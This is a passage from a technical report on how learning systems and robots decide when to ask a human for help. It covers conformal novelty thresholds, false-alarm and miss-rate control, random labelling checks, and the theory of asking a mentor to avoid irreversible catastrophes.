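| Learner asked, one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner asked, a computed confidence threshold for each boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner asked (computed thresholds) and teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 0% |

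Computing the confidence thresholds halved the number of demonstrations compared with the best single threshold the researchers found by hand. Only corrections eliminated collisions, though, because the learner was confident when it made the remaining mistakes, such as merging too close to another car. Corrections alone also took about 150 fewer demonstrations than the complete method. Chernova and Veloso attribute the difference to requests the learner made when it would have acted correctly anyway. But a learner that never asked had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the complete method, and its teacher had to watch constantly.

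These results concern the confidence threshold. The distance threshold was three times the average in every run, so its contribution is unknown. The only teacher was one of the two researchers.

### A threshold from familiar inputs

A designer who wants to control how often the system asks a person about familiar inputs can use the quantile rule, which sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of the familiar inputs in a calibration set, say 5%, score above it. The factor of three is not based on that rate.

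The calibration set has to be separate from the reference set. If the same inputs were in both, each would be its own nearest neighbour and score zero. The threshold would then be zero, and the system would ask about almost every new input.

Conformal anomaly detection makes the quantile rule exact. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain it alongside a software package that applies it to any novelty score. For a new input *x* and *m* calibration inputs, the system computes a p-value:

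*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of *x*) / (*m* + 1)

The system asks for an explanation when *p*(*x*) is at or below a chosen level. With *m* = 99 calibration scores and a level of 5%, it asks when at most four of those scores are at least as high as the new one, since (1 + 4) / 100 = 0.05. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest calibration score, and the system asks when the new score exceeds it.

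This works because a familiar input's score is one more draw from the same source as the other 99, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Five of those places trigger a request, so a familiar input has a 5% chance of triggering one. This holds however the score is computed, whether by nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance or another method.

This method assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration inputs and the new familiar input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random photographs from one source satisfy this assumption, but consecutive video frames and readings from a machine that is wearing out do not.

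The size of the calibration set limits how low a designer can usefully set the level. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*m* + 1), so with 99 calibration inputs it is 0.01. At a level of 0.1%, a system with that set would never ask, however strange the input, and it would need at least 999 calibration inputs before it could. When familiar examples are scarce, the designer can split them into several parts and score each part against the others, so every example is used for both reference and calibration. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the exact guarantee doesn't carry over to these methods.

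### What a 5% guarantee leaves out

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have collected. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that the rate for the one set a designer has may be higher. If the inputs are independent and *m* = 99, the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across calibration sets and exceeds 8% for roughly one set in ten. With 999 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but these can make the system detect fewer novel inputs.

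The guarantee covers only familiar inputs. Calibration adjusts the threshold but doesn't make the novelty score any better at detecting novel inputs. If the score were a random number, the system would still have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would also ask about only 5% of novel inputs. It would ask about even fewer if the score tended to rate novel inputs as more familiar than ordinary ones, as some scores did with hateful messages.

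The false-alarm rate also applies to each input separately, so the number of false alarms a person must answer depends on how often inputs arrive. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a level of 0.1% on data that arrive every ten seconds, which means a false alarm about every three hours. At 5%, there would be one every 200 seconds.

For a robot, a false-alarm rate per task is more useful than a rate per step. If the robot checks its score at 200 steps, a 5% rate per step means ten false alarms per task on average. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) instead calibrates on whole runs by an expert. It uses half of the runs to find the average score at each moment and in each part of the image. It then takes each remaining run's largest deviation from that average and sets the threshold at a high quantile of these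 deviations. This limits how many normal runs have any false alarms. Because the threshold also follows the average score over time, it suits tasks like those of O'Mahoney and Havoutis, in which distances grew towards the end even when the robot succeeded.

### When most requests are unnecessary

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are novel. It detects 90% of the novel inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

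| | Inputs | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 90 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 requests, about 15%, are warranted. The threshold is working as intended, but most of the requests the person answers will be about familiar inputs, because these outnumber novel ones by 99 to 1. If 10% of inputs were novel, the same system would make 900 warranted requests and 450 unwarranted ones.

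For half the requests in the original example to be warranted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% while the detection rate stayed the same. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so this usually requires a better novelty score.

Designers can also control the share of requests that are false alarms, known as the false discovery rate. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, needs a batch of *n* p-values. The system sorts them from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*/*n* times the chosen rate, and asks about the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values. For the system to make 100 requests out of 10,000 inputs at a false discovery rate of 20%, the hundredth p-value must be at most 0.002. A p-value that small requires at least 499 calibration inputs.

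All these p-values depend on the same calibration set. This could have invalidated the procedure, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the rate on average. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated it on the public Shuttle dataset, with 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 20%. The system found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the inputs it flagged were false alarms. Few applications will have anomalies this easy to detect.

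The procedure needs all the p-values at once, so it suits a reviewer who works through a queue at the end of the day, but not a robot that must decide immediately whether to ask a question. Versions exist for inputs that arrive one at a time, but a system using them asks less readily because it has to decide on each input without knowing what comes next.

### When familiar inputs change

A threshold calibrated in summer may be wrong in winter. The images are darker, so every novelty score rises a little and the system starts asking about ordinary rooms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* recommends watching for a sudden increase in requests as a sign that the model no longer suits its surroundings. The two-window test is a more formal way to detect this.

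One remedy is to give some calibration inputs more weight than others. The threshold is then the score above which 5% of the total weight lies. If recent winter images carry most of the weight, the threshold will be close to the one that winter images alone would give. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) learns these weights from the data and bounds false alarms without assuming exchangeability. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins* also cites proofs that ordinary conformal thresholds still have a guarantee, though a weaker one, under many kinds of dependence between inputs.

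The system can also adjust the threshold using the answers it gets. In a simple version that aims to keep false alarms at 5% of inputs, it raises the threshold by 0.95 of a small step each time a person calls a request a false alarm, and lowers it by 0.05 of a step after every other input. The increases and decreases balance when 5% of inputs are false alarms. A larger step lets the threshold adapt faster but makes it fluctuate more.

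A system can use the answers to its own requests to control its false alarms, because every false alarm reaches a person. It gets no such feedback on misses, since it acts on those inputs without asking. If it adjusts its threshold only from these answers, it could keep its false alarms at 5% for months while missing more and more novel inputs.

### Controlling misses with random checks

To measure misses, a person has to check inputs that the system did not flag. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) builds a method around such checks. Its main example is a system that can label brain scans only as healthy or as showing Alzheimer's disease. Giving one of those labels to a scan that shows another disease is worse than sending a specialist a scan that didn't need review.

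Vishwakarma and colleagues call familiar inputs positives, which makes their title confusing. Their "false positive" is a miss, meaning a novel input that the system accepts as familiar. In the work on conformal p-values, a false positive is a false alarm, meaning a familiar input that the system flags. A "false positive rate below 5%" therefore refers to opposite errors in the two literatures, as Vishwakarma and colleagues note. Their score is also the reverse of a novelty score, with high values for familiar inputs. The account below converts both literatures' terms to misses, false alarms and novelty scores.

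There was good reason to focus on misses. On OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests, thresholds set for 5% false alarms missed between 60% and 96% of novel inputs. At those miss rates, the system in the base-rate example would make between 4 and 40 warranted requests a day instead of 90, and would still make 495 unwarranted ones.

Their system works as follows:

1. At the start it asks about every input.
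2. Once it has a threshold, it asks about every input that scores above it. It also asks about a random sample of the others, choosing each with probability *p*, which was 20% in the experiments.
3. The person labels the input as familiar or novel.
4. For each possible threshold, the system estimates the share of novel inputs that it would miss, and adds a margin for uncertainty.
5. It picks the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, since a higher threshold means fewer requests.

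People see all of the flagged inputs but only a fifth of the others, so each novel input found by a random check counts as 1/*p*, or five, in the estimate. If people have confirmed 190 novel inputs among those flagged and 2 among the random checks, the 2 stand for 10, and the estimated miss rate is 10 / (190 + 10) = 5%. Without random checks, the estimate at the current threshold would be zero, and the system would treat asking less as safe.

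The margin is needed because a threshold based on a few lucky observations could be far too high. It is

ψ = √{ (3*c* / *N*) [2 log log(3*cN* / 2) + log(2*L* / δ)] }

where *N* is the number of novel inputs confirmed so far, *L* is the number of possible thresholds, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The factor *c* equals 1 − β + β/*p*², where β is the share of confirmed novel inputs that came from random checks. Checking less often saves labels but can widen the margin, because each miss it finds has to stand for more unseen ones.

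An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow because it is designed for a single check of the data, and this system checks again after every input. The double logarithm comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average can deviate from the true mean over unlimited time. It makes the margin valid at all times and thresholds simultaneously. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate stays within the limit once the system has seen enough novel inputs for the theorem to apply, as long as the kinds of input don't change.

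Such a strong guarantee requires many human confirmations. With 1,000 possible thresholds and δ = 0.2, the margin doesn't fall to 5 percentage points until people have confirmed nearly 17,000 novel inputs, and until then the system asks about everything. In their experiments, the researchers used smaller constants in the formula, chosen by simulating coin tosses and keeping the failure rate below 5%, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

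That version kept misses below 5%, both on artificial scores and when the familiar inputs were photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The usual fixed threshold, set for 5% false alarms, far exceeded that limit. An adaptive threshold without the margin for uncertainty also exceeded it, but by less.

The rarer novel inputs are, the longer the system must ask about every input. On the artificial scores, this took an average of 1,770 inputs when 20% were novel and 14,167 when 2.5% were, or about 354 novel inputs in each case. In the base-rate example, where 1% of 10,000 daily inputs are novel, collecting that many would take about three and a half days and 35,000 requests. That might be acceptable for a hospital where specialists already read every scan, but not for a household robot.

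### Learning a better score from the same answers

Adjusting the threshold can't help much when the score poorly separates familiar inputs from novel ones. *ASAT* (adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold; Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the same labels to adjust the threshold and improve the score.

ASAT computes its score with a small neural network that takes features from an image classifier. When people have confirmed enough additional novel inputs (100 at first, up to 1,000 later), ASAT retrains this network to accept as many familiar inputs and as few of the confirmed novel ones as possible. Training also produces a threshold, but ASAT discards it because it might allow too many misses, and finds another using the method of Vishwakarma and colleagues. ASAT switches to the new score only if that score would accept clearly more familiar inputs than the old one.

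With CIFAR-10 as the familiar inputs, ASAT kept misses below 5% and eventually made fewer requests than adjusting the threshold alone. When it started from a common score based on the classifier's outputs, it increased the share of familiar inputs accepted without asking by more than 40%. It was slower to start because its changing score requires a wider margin. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels to tell familiar inputs from novel ones exceeded the 5% limit, so explicit control of misses was needed to stay within it.

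Yamada and colleagues prove their guarantee for a stricter variant of ASAT, which sets the threshold for a new score using only labels collected after training that score. It keeps the old score in use until it has enough of these labels. In the experiments, ASAT instead reused the training labels to set the threshold, which is a version of the mistake of calibrating on the reference set. A score usually looks better on inputs it was trained on, so the estimated miss rate could be too low. Misses still stayed within the limit, and the researchers leave open why.

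They also ran ASAT on 100,000 artificial inputs, of which 20% were novel, with different limits on misses:

| Limit on misses | Inputs before it stopped asking about everything | Misses at the end | False alarms at the end | False alarms with the ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 0.2% | 50.4% | 28.9% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 4.2% | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 672 | 9.0% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 209 | 19.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

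Reducing the limit on misses from 5% to 1% made the system ask about every input for 26 times as long, and after that it asked about half of all familiar inputs. A designer can limit either misses or false alarms, but has to accept the resulting rate of the other. Which error to limit depends on the consequences of each.

The two kinds of control also need different data and fail for different reasons. A threshold set to limit false alarms needs only familiar examples, so it can be ready on the first day, but it becomes unreliable when familiar inputs change. A threshold set to limit misses needs hundreds of confirmed novel inputs. Changes in familiar inputs can increase the number of requests it triggers but don't affect its miss rate. It becomes unreliable when a different kind of novelty appears, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to detect the unexpected.

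Both groups tested this by changing the novel images halfway through a run. When the new images looked more like the familiar ones than the old images had, the miss rate rose above 5%. To recover, the system estimates its miss rate only from the most recent confirmed novel inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues found that the system detected the change sooner with a window of 5,000 inputs than with one of 10,000, but the smaller window's wider margin kept it asking more than necessary, so they preferred 10,000. They also tried emptying the window as soon as the estimated miss rate minus the margin exceeded 5%. This stopped the misses at once, but the system had to ask about everything again for a while.

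In one such test, ASAT initially missed more than the system with a fixed score, because it had specialised in the earlier kind of novelty. It recovered quickly and then did better. Still, a score trained to recognise past surprises is partly specific to them, so a designer who expects very varied surprises might also run a plain distance score.

### Paying for the checks

These experiments used many labels. With a 5% limit on misses and random checks of 20%, people labelled 46,229 of ASAT's 100,000 artificial inputs. Roughly 14,000 of those labels came from the random checks. Lowering the random checks to 5% reduced the total to 36,235 and left the miss rate almost unchanged, so 20% was more than this test needed.

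Random checks find even fewer misses per request when novelty is rare. In the base-rate example, the system leaves 9,415 inputs a day unflagged. Checking 20% of them would take 1,883 requests a day, more than three times the number the threshold triggers, and would find about two misses. Checking 1% would take 94 requests a day and find one miss every ten days. A designer in that position could keep a low checking rate and accept that the estimate will take months to become precise.

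The checks don't have to interrupt anybody, because the estimate of misses doesn't need the labels immediately. A person could label a sample of the day's unflagged inputs in one sitting by answering a yes-or-no question about each. Asking them to explain a randomly chosen ordinary input would waste their time, so the system should request explanations only for flagged inputs. Both methods assume that the people answering are always right, so the quality of the labels also matters.

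In the loop described at the start of this report, the system stores each answer so that similar inputs become familiar. Vishwakarma and colleagues use labels to move the threshold, and ASAT also uses them to retrain the score, but in both systems a confirmed novel input remains novel however often its kind comes up. With nearest-neighbour distance, a newly stored input can lower other inputs' scores but never raise them, so an old threshold gradually becomes too high, and the system has fewer false alarms but more misses than the designer intended. Recomputing the calibration scores fixes this and takes little computation, because each calibration input has to be compared only with the new entry. The calibration set should also gain examples of whatever has just become familiar.

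If the threshold controls misses, the system would have to remove from its estimate any inputs that an answer has made familiar. An explanation that covers a whole class of inputs could remove dozens at once. The margin would then widen and the threshold would fall, so a good explanation could make the system ask more often for a while.

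## What can be proved about asking when far from past experience

A calibrated threshold limits how often a system errs, but it counts every error equally, however severe. A single error by a self-driving car or a surgical robot can do damage that no later success makes up for. Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley, prove that an agent facing such errors can do almost as well as the person it asks, while asking on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, considered an agent that aims only to avoid irreparable errors, which they call catastrophes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, considered an agent that also aims to do the job well.

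### One attempt and a mentor

In both papers, an agent makes *T* decisions in a row and can never start over. On each step it observes its state, a list of *n* numbers, and picks one of a finite set of actions. Before acting, it can ask a mentor, who demonstrates the action they would take in that state but doesn't explain why. The agent begins with no experience and never observes how much risk it is running, so it learns only from the mentor's replies.

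The agent has to keep two quantities low. One is regret, defined here as the mentor's result minus the agent's. Boult and colleagues instead compared an action with the best one available, but this mentor may be imperfect. In the earlier paper, the result is the probability of completing all *T* steps without a catastrophe, with agent and mentor judged on the same states. A low average risk per step isn't enough, because an agent that is 99.999% safe on each step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million steps. The total regret therefore has to approach zero as *T* grows.

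The other quantity is the number of requests, which has to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than *T*, so the request rate falls towards zero. For example, an agent that asked √*T* times would ask on 10% of 100 steps but on only 0.1% of a million.

The agent can save requests only if an answer for one state is useful in others. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization:

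|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *L* ‖*s* − *s*′‖

Here π(*s*) is the mentor's action in state *s*, and μ(*s*, *a*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step after taking action *a*. The left side is how much this probability falls if the agent is in *s* but takes the mentor's action for *s*′. The right side is the distance between the two states times a constant *L*. If *L* is 1 and the states are 0.01 apart, the probability falls by at most one percentage point.

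### Why nearby advice is not enough

Local generalization alone does not solve the problem. In the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues construct a case in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe, but any agent whose number of requests grows sublinearly is almost certain to cause one.

The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. With 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of at most 0.00005, in the middle of a section, and 0.000025 on average. An agent that makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 times has no answer for at least 9,000 of the sections. It has to guess in those sections, so it is wrong on about 45% of steps. Each error adds very little risk, but together they reduce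 the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

To rule out such cases, both papers assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if errors were harmless. For example, the rule "Brake if the car ahead is closer than *x* metres" defines such a class, because only *x* is unknown. The class in the construction could not be learned even then, because it allows any pattern of safe actions across any number of sections.

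The usual measure of this is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of states on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of two actions. It is 1 for the braking rule. The proofs require a finite VC dimension and states that arrive with some randomness, so that an adversary cannot keep placing them where the agent is unsure. The states can be arbitrary if the class meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension.

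### The asking rule

The agent in the later paper combines an ordinary learning algorithm, the default, with a distance test. The default can be a weighted vote among candidate policies in which a policy loses weight each time it disagrees with the mentor. On each step the agent does the following:

1. It observes the state, and the default proposes an action.
2. It finds the nearest stored state for which the mentor gave *that same action*.
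3. If no such state lies within the threshold ε, it asks, takes the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. With a small fixed probability it also makes a routine request, whose answer trains the default.

Because of the second step, whether the agent asks depends on the action the default proposes as well as on how novel the state is. Suppose states lie on a line, ε is 0.1, and the mentor has said "brake" at 0.20 and "continue" at 0.50. A new state at 0.25 is only 0.05 from the nearest stored state, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour score would not trigger a request. If the default proposes braking, the agent brakes without asking. If the default proposes continuing, the agent asks, because the nearest "continue" answer is 0.25 away, which is more than ε.

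The default rarely makes wrong proposals. Under the distance test, the agent follows a proposal only if the mentor gave the same action for an input within distance ε. Local generalization then limits the extra risk from following a wrong proposal to *L*ε, so if the default makes *M* wrong proposals, the agent's total extra risk is at most *L*ε*M*.

Without the default, the agent could be wrong on every step, and the limit would be *L*ε*T*. To bring this limit near zero, ε would have to be smaller than 1/*T*, and a threshold that small could lead the agent to ask on nearly every step.

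### Counting the requests

To count the requests that the distance test triggers, Plaut and colleagues divide them into two groups.

The default's proposal was wrong in at most *M* of the agent's requests. In the rest, it matched the mentor's answer. Suppose two of these remaining requests had the same answer, such as "brake". When the second state arrived, the agent had already stored the first with "brake", and the default was proposing "brake" again. The agent would not have asked if the two states had been within ε of each other. So all the states in this group that share an answer are more than ε apart.

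A bounded region can contain only a limited number of such states. If we draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each state, the balls don't overlap, and each has a volume proportional to εⁿ, so the number of states is at most a constant times 1/εⁿ. The same limit applies to each action separately.

The agent can ask about two states that are close together, as the earlier paper points out, so the simpler claim that all the states it asks about are far apart is false. If the default proposes "continue" twice in almost the same place, where the mentor has only ever said "brake", the agent asks both times.

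The later paper sets ε = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)). At this value 1/εⁿ equals ε*T*, so the number of mutually distant states matches the cost, up to the factor *L*, of an agent that erred by the full ε on every step. A larger threshold would increase that cost, and a smaller one would increase the number of states. For a million steps, ignoring constants:

| | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold ε | 0.01 | 0.28 |
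| Mutually distant states, 1/εⁿ | 10,000 | 285,000 |
| Routine requests | 100,000 | 534,000 |
| Wrong proposals, *M* | 10 | 1.9 |
| Total extra risk, with *L* = 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

The theorem limits requests to the order of *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). The exponent is 5/6 in 2 dimensions and 21/22 in 10, so for *T* = 1,000,000 the formula gives 100,000 and 534,000 requests. The counts of distant states are within those limits, and routine requests take up most of the allowance. The default needs routine requests because it would otherwise get no correction in familiar states. They resemble the random checks of Vishwakarma and colleagues, and making fewer of them has a similar effect. If the mentor corrects the default on only one step in ten, the default makes about ten times as many wrong proposals before it learns.

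The upper limit on the request rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Halving it requires a task 64 times as long in 2 dimensions and about 4 million times as long in 10.

Constant factors weaken the limit further. For states at most 1 apart, the proof allows about 3/εⁿ distant states per action in 2 dimensions but about 1,150/εⁿ in 10. In 10 dimensions, this puts the limit at over 300 million requests in a million steps, and the limit stays above the number of steps until *T* exceeds 10³³. The theorem therefore can't rule out a request on every step, though this doesn't mean that a real agent would ask that often.

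The argument also works with other thresholds. The earlier paper uses a smaller one, *T*^(−2/(2*n*+1)), or about 0.004 in the 2-dimensional example. Using that threshold in the later paper's general bounds, with *T*^(2*n*/(2*n*+1)) routine requests, lowers the exponent slightly, from 5/6 to 4/5.

### From avoiding disaster to doing the job

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent's total extra risk in the earlier paper shrinks like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and its requests grow like *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). In the 2-dimensional example, this gives a risk of about 0.06 with 251,000 requests. The later paper's method needs only 100,000 requests but allows a slightly higher risk. It also works with a wide range of default algorithms.

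An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still be useless, for example by never acting. The later paper's main advance is a proof that an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor, with a sublinear number of requests, when some actions can't be undone. The earlier paper had left this question open.

The new definition of regret is the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start from the same state and then follow their own paths. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a choice between two actions, one leading to "Heaven", where every later reward is high, and the other to "Hell", where every later reward is low. Some earlier definitions compare the agent only with what was still possible in the states it reached. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell incurs no regret there because no action is better than any other. Under the new definition,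 its regret is nearly the maximum possible.

The proof reuses the result about catastrophes. Since the agent never observes the risk, its behaviour doesn't depend on what μ measures, and the limit on extra risk holds for any μ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues let μ be the probability that the next state falls in some chosen set. The limit on extra risk then becomes a limit on how far the agent's likely states can drift from the mentor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, that drift reduces reward by at most about *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) per step, so regret over *T* steps is at most of the order of *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), the same exponent as for requests.

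So the average regret per step goes to zero, but a million steps is too few for the theorem to guarantee much. In 2 dimensions, the power term alone gives a regret of 100,000 out of a possible million. The full bound also includes a logarithm, which is about 14 here. With *L* = 1 and the simplest class of policies, the bound is then above the maximum possible regret.

### Learning without any mistakes

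An older theory, *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), sets a stricter standard. The learner must either give an accurate output or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct output. One inaccurate output makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen level and the number of "I don't know" responses below a fixed limit.

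Such a learner's certainty need not depend on how close a new case is to past ones. In one of the paper's examples, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. With 10 patrons, there are 90 possible pairs for these two roles. The learner keeps every pair that fits what it has observed, and says "I don't know" only when the remaining pairs lead to different predictions. Each answer it then receives rules out at least one pair, so it needs at most 89 answers to cover all 1,024 possible groups. It can be certain about a group it has never seen, but still have to ask about one that differs by a single person from a group it knows.

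Banning mistakes can greatly increase the number of answers a learner needs. Suppose that the correct output is "true" only when certain features, out of *n*, are all present. A learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but one that may not guess can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) answers, or about a million for 40 features. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent make a few wrong choices, which is acceptable only because the distance test limits the harm from each one.

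### Where the assumptions may fail

The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it needs distances that satisfy local generalization. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rises gradually with size, advice about a 3 mm spot is also good for one of 3.1 mm. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the encoding has to place those two spots far apart. They acknowledge that assuming such distances is like assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. In high dimensions, distances fail and the guarantee is also weak. With 512 features, the threshold for a million steps would be 0.97, nearly the full width of a region 1 unit across, and the agent would make routine requests on about 99% of steps.

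The proof requires the mentor to answer every request immediately and according to one fixed policy. If the mentor missed 1% of 10,000 requests, the agent would have to act alone in 100 unfamiliar states, and the proof does not limit the damage in any of them. The mentor may be imperfect, but if the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during the task, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's chance will be close to 10% or lower.

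The proofs also assume that no time passes while the mentor replies, since the question, the answer and the action all belong to one step. Chernova and Veloso likewise assumed that their learner could stop. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres while its driver takes five seconds to respond. The car would have to recognise the unfamiliar state 150 metres in advance or know a safe way to wait, and it is hard to judge whether pulling over is safe in an unfamiliar place.

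Some systems can still ask for help after making an error. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) designed robots that learn to detect and avoid states they can't leave without help, such as when an arm has pushed an object off the table. They call these states irreversible, but a person can put the object back, whereas the errors in Plaut and colleagues' model can't be repaired.

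Computation is another obstacle. For one version of the default, there can be up to (41*T*)^*d* candidate policies, where *T* is the number of steps and *d* is the VC dimension. For a million steps, that is 41 million policies when *d* is 1 and about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ when *d* is 2. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent some data at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

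### What an explanation would have to guarantee

A mentor who says "brake" gives the agent an answer that it can reuse within ε of the current state. An explanation such as "brake whenever the road is wet" could cover a far larger region *G*, but neither theorem applies to it. To extend the proof, one would have to assume that the agent can tell which states belong to *G*, and that the recommended action *a* is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice throughout:

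μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *a*) ≤ *L*ε for every state *s* in *G*

The agent could then follow the rule anywhere in *G* without asking, and only states outside *G* would add to the count of mutually distant states.

An explanation could also reduce the number of dimensions. If a mentor said that only 2 of 10 features matter, the million-step example would need about 10,000 distant states instead of 285,000. This would be safe only if local generalization held when the agent measured distance by those two features alone. The same advice would have to be right for any two states that match on both features, however much they differ in the other eight.

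In the bar, one answer about one group may rule out only one of the 90 pairs, while the explanation "Ann starts the fights" rules out all but 9. But if Bob starts them, the learner has ruled out the right pair and may make confident errors about groups of every kind. A demonstration carries less of this risk because the agent relies on it only in similar situations. The passenger who says to slow down for anything black and shiny may not mean a polished black car in the next lane, and the proof would not limit the harm from braking for it.

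## When distance is the wrong signal for asking

A system asks for help in order to avoid mistakes, but a distance measures only unfamiliarity. Putting the two together gives four cases:

| | The system would get it right | The system would get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A robot drives down a corridor it has used many times. | A robot lowers a ring over a peg, as it has done before, but the fit is tight and the ring jams. |
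| Novel input | A cart's motor pushes harder than ever before, but the program balancing the pole still makes the right moves. | A system that can label brain scans only as healthy or as Alzheimer's disease receives a scan of a tumour. |

A novelty threshold triggers a request in the bottom row but not in the top row. The robot therefore jams the ring without asking, and it asks a pointless question about the cart. Neither mistake is a false alarm or a miss in detecting novelty, so even a perfect novelty detector would lead to the wrong decision in both cells.

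*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives everyday examples of the top right cell, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth or placing an object on a crowded shelf. The robot may have been in such positions often, but they leave little room for error, and distance doesn't measure how much precision a position requires. Distance and failure are still related, as the *DistAL* results showed, but other signals are designed to predict the error more directly.

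### Confidence in the middle of a ring

The most common alternative to distance is a classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen output. Low confidence can reveal familiar, ambiguous inputs, but it is much less reliable for detecting novel ones.

Chernova and Veloso's ring of stored inputs shows why. Suppose the inputs that call for "brake" lie on a circle of radius 1, and an equal number that call for "continue" lie on a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. A simple classifier fits a Gaussian, or bell-shaped distribution, to each group. Both Gaussians have their peak at the centre, where there are no data. At distance *r* from the centre, the odds in favour of "brake" are

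9 exp(−8*r*² / 9)

This gives a confidence of 79% on the inner circle, where the teacher has braked, and 90% at the empty centre. A system that asked whenever its confidence was below 85% would ask about situations it had seen many times, but not about the centre.

Nearest-neighbour distance handles this case well. With 100 inputs spaced evenly around each circle, Chernova and Veloso's rule of three times the average spacing gives a threshold of 0.38, and the centre is 1 away from the nearest stored input. Mahalanobis distance would fail because the centre is also the mean, so its distance would be zero.

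Neural networks can make the same kind of error. In *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017), a classifier trained on points from three rings divided the whole plane among the three classes and mislabelled most of it. *Distance Learner* (2022) reports that a standard classifier's confidence stayed near 100% even very far from its training data, while a network trained to predict the distance to each class labelled only points close to a class. Both experiments used small artificial datasets, so they don't show how often the error happens in large models.

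### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task on different samples of the data. The models tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere, so disagreement is a sign that the system may need help.

In ThriftyDAgger, a robot learns from a person's demonstrations and hands control to the person when it needs another demonstration. The method trains several policies, each on a random resample of the demonstrations, and computes the variance of the actions they propose. If three policies all propose moving the gripper by 2 mm, the variance is 0. If they propose −4, 1 and 6 mm, it is 16.7 mm². Hoque and colleagues call this variance novelty, although it doesn't measure distance to stored inputs.

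Disagreement between models can fail where distance works, because the models usually share a design and much of their data, so they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *DistAL* and Chew Chia and colleagues both reported discouraging results for a version that takes less compute, which samples several actions from one policy. Those results are a reason for caution about ensembles, but they don't test them directly because neither study trained a full ensemble.

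Another option is to predict disagreement between the robot and its teacher. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) explains that LazyDAgger trains a classifier to predict when the two would choose clearly different actions, so that the teacher doesn't have to supply an action at every step. Hoque and colleagues object that the size of the difference is a poor guide to risk. A large difference may be harmless while the gripper moves through empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp.

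### A predicted value that stays low

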